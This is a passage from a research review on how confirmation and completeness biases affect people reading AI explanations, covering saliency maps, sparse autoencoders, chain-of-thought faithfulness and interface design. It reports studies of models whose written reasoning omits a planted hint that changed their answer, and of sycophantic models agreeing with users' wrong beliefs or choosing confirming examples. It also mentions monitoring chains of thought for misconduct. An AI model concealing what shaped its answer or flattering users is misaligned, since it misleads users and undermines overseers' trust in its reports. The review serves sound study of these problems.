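Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second analysis, which estimated how much weight people gave the AI. The weight was 0.60 when the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the person's first estimate and 0.43 when it was further away. However, both groups included only cases where the person's final estimate was wrong by more than five points. For example, if a pathologist's first estimate was 40% and the AI's correct estimate was 60%, the analysis would exclude her for changing her answer to 58% but include her for changing it only to 42%. This makes experts look less willing to accept advice that contradicts them. The same filter could not exclude people for following the AI when its estimate was close to their first one, because in that group the researchers kept only cases where the AI was also wrong.

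The difference was smaller on a simpler measure of reliance, which was 0.55 for advice close to the first estimate and 0.49 for distant advice. Experts were also more confident when the AI's advice was close to their estimate, rating their confidence 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24. Here, agreement reassured people who were wrong, although agreement between two imperfect judges is normally a good reason for confidence.

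The timer made people rely on the AI more, raising the reliance measure from 0.49 to 0.55. The researchers also report that it weakened confirmation bias, because the 0.61 figure was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it. But the same drop would occur if people simply gave the AI more weight, about 44% instead of 35%. The timer result is therefore evidence about reliance, and only weak evidence of whether people in a hurry favour advice that agrees with them.

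### Testing whether a saliency map depends on the model

Researchers who develop explanation methods also have to read explanations, and they have their own expectations. If a saliency map for a photo of a bird highlights the bird, it is tempting to conclude that the map shows what the model used. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a way to test this by destroying what the model has learned:

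1. Take a trained image classifier and make a saliency map for one photo.
2. Replace the learned weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make a new map for the same photo.
3. Continue towards the input, one layer at a time, until all the weights are random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with a measure such as rank correlation, which checks whether the pixels come in the same order of importance.

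A map that still looks much the same at the end can't be showing what the model learned, because nothing learned is left. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produced maps that did not depend on the model. They compared these methods to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without a model or training.

The gradient-times-input method shows how this can happen. It multiplies each pixel's value by the output's sensitivity to that pixel. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have a value of zero, so the result for them is zero whatever the model does. Only the digit can appear in the map, even if the sensitivities are random. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a similar result with a picture of a bird. The bird's outline stayed visible in the gradient-times-input map throughout the randomisation, while the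 plain gradient map changed a lot.

A second check shuffles the labels in the training data, so the model can learn nothing meaningful about the pictures. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) shows maps from this check for a handwritten zero. Many methods produced sensible-looking maps, even though the network classified digits no better than chance. Only two of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed both checks.

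Visual and numerical comparisons of maps can disagree. For some methods, the maps before and after randomisation looked very similar, even though a numerical measure distinguished them. The visual comparison is then the better guide to whether a map will mislead people, because readers won't notice a difference that shows up only in a correlation.

When people overrate a chart that matches their expectations, they neglect how likely the same chart would be if they were wrong. Randomising the network is a way to find that probability. A researcher who is 70% sure that a model recognises birds by their shape should ask how likely a bird-shaped map would be if the model didn't use shape. If even a random network gives the same map, the map is no evidence either way, and she should stay at 70%.

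Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the model and still misrepresent it. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) therefore adds another test that removes the highlighted pixels from the training images and trains new classifiers on what remains. If accuracy falls sharply, the pixels were useful for the task. But the new classifiers are different models, so the drop doesn't show that the original model used those pixels.

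### A neuron that seems to have one meaning

Researchers also try to explain individual parts of a language model. A common method is to run many sentences through the model, pick out those that a particular neuron responds to most strongly, and look for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, could appear to have one clear meaning with one collection of sentences and a different meaning with another.

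Suppose a neuron responds to both place names and musical instruments. In a collection of travel writing, the sentences that activate it most might all mention cities, and a researcher would call it a place-name neuron. In a collection of concert reviews, they might all mention violins. Both lists are accurate, but each covers only part of what the neuron responds to. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how narrow ordinary text collections are and partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its internal space.

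Treating the first list as the neuron's whole meaning is completeness bias. More sentences from the same source may not help, because ten thousand more pages of travel writing might contain hardly any violins. The researchers recommend using several datasets, which works if the datasets differ enough. Confirmation bias could then make the mistake harder to correct, for example if the researcher dismisses the violins as noise because she already has a name for the neuron.

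### Readable features from random networks

Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to avoid relying on neurons with several meanings. At each word, a language model's internal state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list by adding together a few patterns from a much larger dictionary. Each pattern is called a "feature" and ideally has one meaning, such as legal terms. There may be tens of thousands of features, so researchers often use another language model to describe each one from the text that activates it most, then test whether the description predicts where else the feature is active.

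In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomisation idea to this process. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of features from the random models predicted activity about as well as descriptions of features from the trained ones.

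The researchers also tested the model with fresh random numbers each time a word appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice. The descriptions then did little better than guessing, which shows that descriptions can fail the test. Descriptions of a random network can pass it because the network still processes the same word consistently. If "bank" always enters as the same list of numbers, random but fixed arithmetic will turn it into a recognisable pattern, and "the word bank" will correctly describe a feature. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model had learned that feature.

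The features did differ in ways the scores missed. In random models, they tended to respond to one or a few words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract meanings. The scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models. They explicitly do not claim that the autoencoders learn nothing from them.

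In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. In one version, the dictionary patterns started random and could move only a limited distance during training. Descriptions of its features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. The two autoencoders also did about equally well (0.73 against 0.72) at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing what language people speak there.

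The results were close partly because the restricted version could still learn a lot. Each pattern had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which let it turn by up to 37 degrees and reach a similarity of 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to the old one. That is a large change, because two random directions in the main experiment's space of about 2,300 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the patterns completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and the autoencoder reproduced only 58% of the variation in the model's internal states, down from 85%. Training the patterns therefore improved both measures, although the fixed version matched the trained one on a test of whether single features could identify topics and other concepts.

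Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment is more relevant to completeness bias. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features so that they could check how many an autoencoder found. In the more realistic setting, three of the four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth design found 43% of the features. A researcher could easily take the 71% to mean that the autoencoder had found most of the features.

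### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond, because it tested a huge number of spots without allowing for chance. If you test 200 spots where nothing is happening and accept any result with a p-value below 5%, you should expect about ten false discoveries.

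*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has a deeper form of the same problem. In the paper's simplest example, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity could identify positive reviews better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations, but not every effect of this kind.

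For example, suppose a classifier can read sentiment from a trained model's internal state 85% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If the same method gets 75% from a random network, most of the success comes from information already in the words, so the 85% is weaker evidence that the model learned about sentiment than it first appears. The paper recommends comparing the trained model with many random ones. With 20 random networks, a trained model that beats them all has a p-value of 1/21, or just under 5%.

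According to the paper, the more fundamental problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same model equally well, and random baselines don't solve it. For example, if two parts of a model can each produce an answer, a researcher who switches off one will see no change and may wrongly conclude that it plays no role. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because several may be equally simple. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, which would also warn readers against taking the first one as complete.

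Some researchers think that tests for illusions can be too strict. One method replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another input to test whether that part controls the output. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that this could create an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method. A researcher who rejects every explanation that fails some test may therefore reject good ones, and her rejections could be biased if she applies the strictest tests to results she dislikes.

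### Why these cases don't give an error rate

None of these studies of methods measured how often researchers were misled. Adebayo and colleagues showed that some maps would look convincing whatever the model had learned, but a researcher might have distrusted those maps anyway. Heap and colleagues compared automated scores, so no one had to interpret an explanation. Researchers are also more likely to publish the discovery of a striking illusion than a routine check that finds nothing wrong.

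A direct test would give researchers explanations from both trained and random networks without telling them which was which. The researchers would say what each explanation showed about the model and how sure they were. The share of random networks in which they claimed to find something learned would be an error rate, at least for the methods and researchers in the test.

### Three controls and what each one catches

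The controls in this research address different mistakes, so passing one is no reason to skip the others.

| Control | Mistake it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on a random network | Confirmation bias: counting an expected result as support when it would have appeared anyway | An explanation that depends on the model but describes it wrongly |
| Use held-out data from a different source | Completeness bias: treating a few examples as the whole meaning | Anything that is absent from both sources |
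| Write down a prediction before looking | Confirmation bias: stretching an interpretation to fit whatever turns up | Another explanation that makes the same prediction |

The prediction has to be specific enough to be proven wrong. A researcher who thinks a feature represents legal terms should list new sentences she expects to activate it and others she expects not to, then check both. Otherwise she might see it respond to "judge" in a review of a baking contest and decide it represents authority, without noticing that she has changed her theory.

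The choice of sentences matters as much as writing the prediction down. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, a language model used a feature's description to tell 50 text sequences that activated the feature from 50 random ones that didn't. Suppose the feature responds only to the word "plaintiff", but the description is "legal terms". All 50 active sequences would fit the description, and few of the random ones would be about law, so it would get a nearly perfect score despite being much too broad. To expose the mistake, the test would need legal sentences without the word "plaintiff". Wason's students also chose tests that their guesses were almost certain to pass.

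## Reading the explanations and reasoning that language models write

A language model can explain an output in ordinary sentences, so the reader doesn't need to learn how to read a chart. For example, if a loan officer asks why an applicant looks risky, the model might write that she missed three payments last year, which suggests financial strain, so she will probably default.

Prose like this encourages completeness bias because it has no visible gaps. A chart with room for three bars may make a reader wonder about a fourth, but nothing in a paragraph shows where a reason might be missing. The officer's explanation is also a chain with two links, the structure that Korman and Khemlani's participants rated most complete.

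A language model's explanation can encourage confirmation bias because the model can write it to suit the reader. If the officer had first said that she distrusts self-employed applicants, the model might have written about unstable income instead. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time, averaged over seven model families.

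### Text written before and after an answer

An explanation written after an answer can't have affected that answer. A chain of thought is written before the answer and can influence it, because the model generates each new word from all the text so far. But the question also influences the answer directly, and the chain of thought may leave that influence out.

Readers often don't see the chain of thought itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of it.

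People can feel that an explanation helped them understand how a model reached its answer even when the explanation played no part in producing that answer. Palod and colleagues asked people whether the model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered hard maths and science problems. Some participants saw R1's chain of thought, while others saw an argument for R1's answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. Participants said that V3's arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's reasoning. V3's arguments were plausible but not faithful, because V3 had played no part in reaching the answers.

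### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

To find out whether a chain of thought leaves something out, researchers need to know one thing that affected the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues solved this problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by planting the influence themselves. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the method to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It works like this:

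1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. The hints written as text changed the answer 10,276 times, in about a third of the runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then classified the reasoning as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of cases.

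Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer that a user would see, separately, for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Reasoning openly relied on the hint | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
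| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek R1 scored 39% in one experiment and 74.8% in the other. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition, and that the model may have changed between tests. A rate like this therefore applies to a particular set of hints and judge. Readers can't use it to determine how much any given piece of reasoning leaves out, and rates for models with published weights may not hold for closed ones.

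How much a reader misses also depends on what the interface shows. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases where a hint changed the answer. In 55.4% of them the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in another 11.8% it appeared in neither. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time. Young describes the models as suppressing the information, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

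How often the reasoning openly relied on the hint also varied with the type of hint, from 79.4% of cases for a leaked answer key to 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. The 35.5% figure is probably too low, because models sometimes switch to the hinted answer by coincidence. When Young reordered the options without adding any text, models switched to the chosen wrong answer 186 times. If 186 of the 650 switches in the earlier-answer test were also coincidences, and the reasoning never mentioned the hint in those cases, the true rate would be about 50%.

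The result for the professor's opinion is the most relevant to confirmation bias, because a user who states her own view gives the model a similar hint. A simpler check, based mainly on keywords, counted 97.3% of these cases as acknowledging the hint. So the reasoning usually mentioned the professor, but often then gave other grounds for the answer. If a model does this with the loan officer's opinion, she may read the other grounds as independent support and count her own opinion twice.

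Weaknesses in a model's written reasoning can also be hard to see when no one has planted an artificial hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines plainly illogical steps that models wrote without marking them as illogical. People confirmed such steps in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on 13 questions, and in a separate session the same model picked out an illogical step in all 13. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. However, Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, so it would probably have flagged most of the 13 even without such awareness.

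### Guessing which sentence mattered

These experiments show that the text is incomplete, but they don't show how people read it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes three skills in a reader: working out how the steps depend on each other, finding errors, and trusting the output only as far as the visible evidence justifies.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people can tell which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning a later sentence depends on. They had two models solve simple maths problems, then deleted one earlier sentence from the reasoning and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it depended on the deleted one. They turned off random sampling so that only the deletion could cause a change.

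They then showed 80 people the reasoning with one sentence marked as the target and asked which of four earlier sentences it depended on. Exactly one was correct, so guessing would get 25% right. Participants also saw how the target sentence would begin if the correct sentence were missing. They averaged 29% over 50 questions, and nobody reached 50%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a scientific or technical background.

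One example shows why the task is hard. In the problem, a runner does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and another is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The second option is correct, because deleting it makes the model write a different kind of sentence next. The restatement is the natural choice, but without it the model can still get the 60 metres from the original question.

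A reader who chooses the restatement has understood the maths and may be right about where the number came from, because the deletion test can't detect a sentence's influence when the same information is available elsewhere. The low scores show that people who follow the argument still can't tell which sentences the model needed to write the next one, not that they misunderstand the argument.

Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same option, that option was correct only 40% of the time. Scores averaged 37.8% for DeepSeek R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is below chance, perhaps because the wrong sentences made a more plausible story. But all participants saw the same 50 questions, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect.

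### Missing steps, length and tone

People find some errors more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one item each: a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's moral verdict with its reasoning. They left the reasoning intact in some items and put one kind of error into each of the others. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

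| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% |
| Important step left out | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Even when there was no error, 15.5% reported one, so a missing step raised the figure by only about 24 points, compared with more than 50 for a contradiction. This comes close to directly demonstrating completeness bias in prose, although Park and colleagues acknowledge that some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state. Omissions also appear to be the most common fault in what models write. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 check reasoning from six models, it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts.

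A confident tone made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 40.5% of texts with words such as "definitely" and "obvious", compared with 50.4% of texts with words such as "might" and "possibly". These averages include texts without errors, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

Length can have a similar effect on confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked people how likely a model's answer was to be right. The researchers fixed each answer before having the model write explanations of different lengths, so a longer explanation couldn't make the answer more accurate. The longest versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was, for example "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

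Across 179 participants, longer explanations raised confidence but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, participants had more confidence in the right one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word statements, where guessing would give 50%. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, are old by now, but the finding concerns how people respond to length.

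In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people were less confident in their judgments when they had a model's explanation than when they had retrieved source material. This held for both right and wrong judgments, although people were still overconfident when wrong.

### Whether reasoning persuades people of wrong answers

Palod and colleagues' experiment tested trust more directly. Each participant judged eight answers, of which four were right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and the participants were high school graduates who would struggle to solve them alone. Leaving aside a group that saw arguments on both sides, the results were:

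| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but in their table, people who saw the chain of thought accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The conclusion fits the arguments written afterwards better, though acceptance of wrong answers was only about four points higher with them. Each group of 25 people judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

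People who find the reasoning helpful may be the most likely to accept wrong answers. Participants who said that the chain of thought had helped them understand the AI accepted 86.7% of its answers, although only half of all the answers were right. Those who said it hadn't helped accepted 35.6%, and they judged more answers correctly (66.7% against 55.8%). But participants rated the text after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

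### Text that agrees with the reader

Park and colleagues' experiment may also show confirmation bias. The more people agreed with the model's verdict, the less often they reported an error in its reasoning (a correlation of −0.29). But the researchers asked about errors before agreement, and never recorded what participants thought before seeing the verdict. The correlation could therefore also arise without any bias, because someone who spots a contradiction has a good reason to agree less with the conclusion.

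Batista and Griffiths did record people's views first, in a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task with 557 participants. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants guessed the rule, rated how likely their guess was to be right, and then saw a new example from an AI. They did this three times, starting with 2-4-6. For some, GPT-5.1 chose the examples without special instructions on how to choose them. For others, the examples came from a list of random even numbers, regardless of what the participant had guessed.

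Of the people using ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples. Confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 among people using GPT-5.1, but fell by 56.8 points in the random group. When the researchers instructed the AI to give examples that fitted people's guesses, the results were similar to those with ordinary GPT-5.1.

Readers can be misled in this way without any bias of their own if they wrongly assume that the AI picked its example without regard to what they had said. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 50% chance that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and a 50% chance that it is "any even numbers". She tells the AI her guess, and it shows her 8-10-12. If she treats this as a random example that fits the rule, and one in 20 random sets of even numbers goes up by two, Bayes' rule raises her confidence in her guess to 0.5 /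 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95%. But if the AI chose the example because it fitted her guess, she would have seen one like it under either rule, and she should stay at 50%.

Participants found the rule much less often when the AI chose examples to contradict their guesses than when it ignored their guesses. With contradicting examples, 14.1% found the rule, not significantly more than the 8.4% who found it with examples chosen to fit their guesses. An example such as 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two", but someone could replace that guess with "going up by equal steps" and still be wrong.

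The experiment used number puzzles, and the AI supplied examples instead of explaining a model. To test explanations, a researcher could record what loan officers believe about a lending model, then give them all an explanation of the same score. A language model would write each explanation, with access to the officer's belief for a random half of the officers. Any difference between the two groups in how sure they became would be an effect of tailoring the text.

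### Uses for incomplete reasoning

Some researchers think the hint experiments make chains of thought seem less faithful than they are. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it includes. A model's computation is spread over many parts working at once, so any short account of it has to omit something.

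They support this with an experiment that separates two ways a hint can affect an answer: through the model's written reasoning, or directly. First, they gave a model the question without the hint, but with the reasoning it had written when the hint was present. If the hinted answer became more likely, the hint had worked partly through the reasoning. To measure the direct route, they gave the model the hint along with the reasoning it had written without it. In their three smaller models, reasoning that never mentioned a professor's hint still made the hinted answer more likely, so the reasoning helped produce the answer and didn't only justify it.

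Another of their arguments is weaker. They had models write many chains of thought for the same question. For one model and the professor's hint, at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint about 90% of the time. They take this as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is just incompleteness. But if each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time, and a user normally reads only one.

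Zaman and Srivastava's automated judge was also unreliable. It found only 31% of the texts that openly used the hint, and only 36% of the texts it flagged openly used it. The researchers repeated two other tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Even if they are right, incomplete reasoning misleads a reader with completeness bias. Suppose the loan officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model used an applicant's postcode, and its reasoning doesn't mention one. Imagine 200 applications, with the postcode used in 100. If the reasoning mentions the postcode in 25% of the cases where the model used it, and never otherwise, 175 texts won't mention it. The model used the postcode in 75 of those, so the officer should lower her estimate only to 43%. If the reasoning mentions it in 70% of the cases where the model used it, she should lower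 her estimate to 23%. Either way, the omission is some evidence that the model didn't use the postcode, but not enough to rule it out.

Mentioning a factor is much stronger evidence that the model used it than omitting it is evidence that the model did not. If the postcode appears in the reasoning as a reason to refuse the loan, the officer has good grounds to investigate, even though the text may omit other reasons. Developers who use software to scan chains of thought for signs of misconduct rely on the same difference.

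She can also check whether the argument is sound. If the text adds up the applicant's debts incorrectly or invents a missed payment, the argument is faulty regardless of what the model computed. The reasoning doesn't have to be faithful for this check to be useful, but it works best on claims the text states, because participants in Park and colleagues' study often failed to notice a missing step.

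Finally, a model's written reasoning can suggest what to test. If the reasoning emphasizes missed payments, the officer can remove them from the file and run the model again, then do the same with the postcode, which the text never mentioned. A change in the answer shows that the input mattered. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have got the same information from another part of the file, such as the name of the applicant's local branch.

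## Interface changes that show the limits of an explanation

A loan officer won't have time to rerun the model for every applicant, so designers have looked for ways to show on the screen what an explanation leaves out. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on readers and only proposed others. Common design choices may make completeness bias worse.

### Showing only the top few inputs

Charts of feature attributions often show only the largest bars. The employment counsellors in Wan and colleagues' experiment, for example, saw six of the algorithm's 95 inputs. A short list is easier to read, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that people credit the visible items with much of what the missing ones contributed. Wan and colleagues always showed six inputs, so they did not test whether a longer list would have helped.

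In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) discuss their experiment with 32 people who read either a summary or a detailed description of the data used to train an AI system. The summaries sometimes made people doubtful, while the detailed descriptions made them feel they understood more. Similarly, Xuan and colleagues found that people noticed the most gaps in counterfactuals, the format they rated least detailed.

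A short explanation may therefore do less harm if it looks incomplete. A tidy chart with three labelled bars might be worse than an abrupt sentence because the chart looks finished. This is a guess, since neither experiment varied how polished the same content looked.

### Reasons without content

In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let him go first. When he had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if he gave no reason and 94% agreed if he said he was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if he gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

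Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether such "placebic" explanations also work in software. They asked 30 people to plan meals with a mock-up of a diet app, on behalf of a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The table shows how many people in each group agreed with three statements, and how many chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch.

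| Explanation | "I understood how the data was processed" | "The scope and content of the explanations were just right" | "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Placebic | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Real | 6 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

(The statements are shortened.)

The scope column is the most relevant to completeness bias. Eight people thought that explanations with no content covered the right amount, the same number as for the real explanations.

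The groups are very small, and Eiband and colleagues rightly didn't claim statistical significance. If explanations had no effect on the choice of salad, a gap of four people or more between two groups of ten would occur about 9% of the time. One of the placebic explanations also had some content, because it promised the best result to anyone who followed the recommendation. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise.

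Later experiments had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one in which placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it came with bogus explanations than when it came with none.

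Perhaps people overlook an empty reason more easily than a bad one. "The algorithm needs your weight" gives people nothing to dispute, but someone who sees a classifier highlight the sky as evidence of a dog has good reason to doubt the classifier.

A test of what people learned can show that an explanation is empty, even when ratings of trust and satisfaction may not. *Beyond Satisfaction* followed an earlier study by the same team, in which people who got usable advice on chess puzzles did significantly better on tests than people who got placebic (empty) explanations. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a placebic group to experiments, because comparing an explanation with no explanation can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of seeing any reason at all.

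### Formats that raise understanding and formats that raise confidence

An experiment with 280 people on Prolific compared feature attributions, rules and counterfactuals, each shown as text or graphics. Half the participants judged people's risk of obesity and half judged their risk of reoffending. They made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and its explanation, picked the inputs they thought had most influenced the AI's prediction, and could then revise their own. Each combination of explanation type, format and topic had 20 participants, and another 20 per topic saw no explanation.

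Rules worked best on the obesity task. People who read rules had a stronger sense of understanding the model than the others did, and typically about 90% of the inputs they picked were in the explanation. The figure was a little over 50% for feature attributions and about 30% for counterfactuals, the latter being roughly the same as with no explanation. Text helped people pick out the inputs in rules and attributions, but graphics worked better for counterfactuals.

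Graphics also raised people's confidence in their final predictions when the AI had contradicted their initial ones. This happened for predictions of obesity but not of reoffending, so the effect may not be general. How well people felt they understood the model was unrelated to how well they picked its inputs.

The 90% figure is a questionable measure of understanding, because people score higher if they treat the explanation as complete. Suppose a counterfactual mentions only family history and exercise. A participant who picks those two inputs scores 100%. If she also picks calorie intake, her score falls to 67%, even though the model may well have used it and the counterfactual doesn't suggest otherwise. High scores with rules could therefore reflect careful reading, completeness bias or both, and low scores with counterfactuals could mean that people realised other inputs might matter.

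Trust is also a poor guide to choosing a format. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people scored higher on a trust questionnaire with explanations than without, whether the explanations were rules, visuals or ordinary language. In the *Evaluating XAI* experiment, rules improved understanding slightly, but both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong. One reason may be that both formats gave details of a single decision but not the reasoning behind it.

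### A bar for everything not shown

The simplest proposed remedy for a shortened chart is an extra bar for the combined contribution of the inputs left out, like a 34-point bar for the seventeen inputs missing from the three-bar chart. The SHAP software library already adds a bar like this to some of its charts when there are too many inputs to show, but nobody seems to have tested whether it reduces completeness bias.

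The fault-tree findings are the closest evidence, and they are discouraging. But people shown fault trees had to estimate the missing share themselves, whereas the extra bar gives it as a number. Readers can see that this bar is longer than the others without having to think of any hidden inputs.

When the contributions of hidden inputs largely cancel out, separate bars for the positive and negative totals, such as +18 and −16, would work better than a single bar of +2.

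To test the extra bar, a researcher could show each person one of four charts. The three visible inputs would contribute 65 points in every chart, while the hidden inputs would contribute 34 points in two charts and 3 in the other two. One chart in each pair would include the extra bar. The researcher would then ask what share of the total came from the visible inputs. The correct answer is 66% when the hidden inputs contribute 34 points and 96% when they contribute 3. The test needs both cases because a bar that led everyone to answer 66% would make them underestimate the visible inputs' share when it is 96%.

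### Labels that name what is missing

Anik and Bunt propose warning labels for explanations, like the hazard labels on other products. A label on a description of training data might explain that readers can use the description to judge how well the data covers different cases, but not to check whether a particular prediction is correct or fair. They also suggest listing an explanation's "non-goals", such as replacing human judgment. They have not tested these labels.

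Experiments with similar warnings suggest that wording and placement matter. With Tešić and Hahn's warning, counterfactuals no longer led people to recommend things like buying an office plant. The warning described the mistake people were about to make, and it had its own page and a reminder later. The students with fault trees learned only that the list was probably incomplete, and most of their error remained. The law students' note about correlation didn't mention that the model might use race even if the explanation didn't show it, and many of them still trusted the model.

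A useful label would therefore warn against a particular mistake. The label for the feature importance chart in Xuan and colleagues' reading test might be "This chart does not show whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the risk." Designers would also have to put the label where users will read it, even when the AI's output matches what they already think and they have little reason to read closely.

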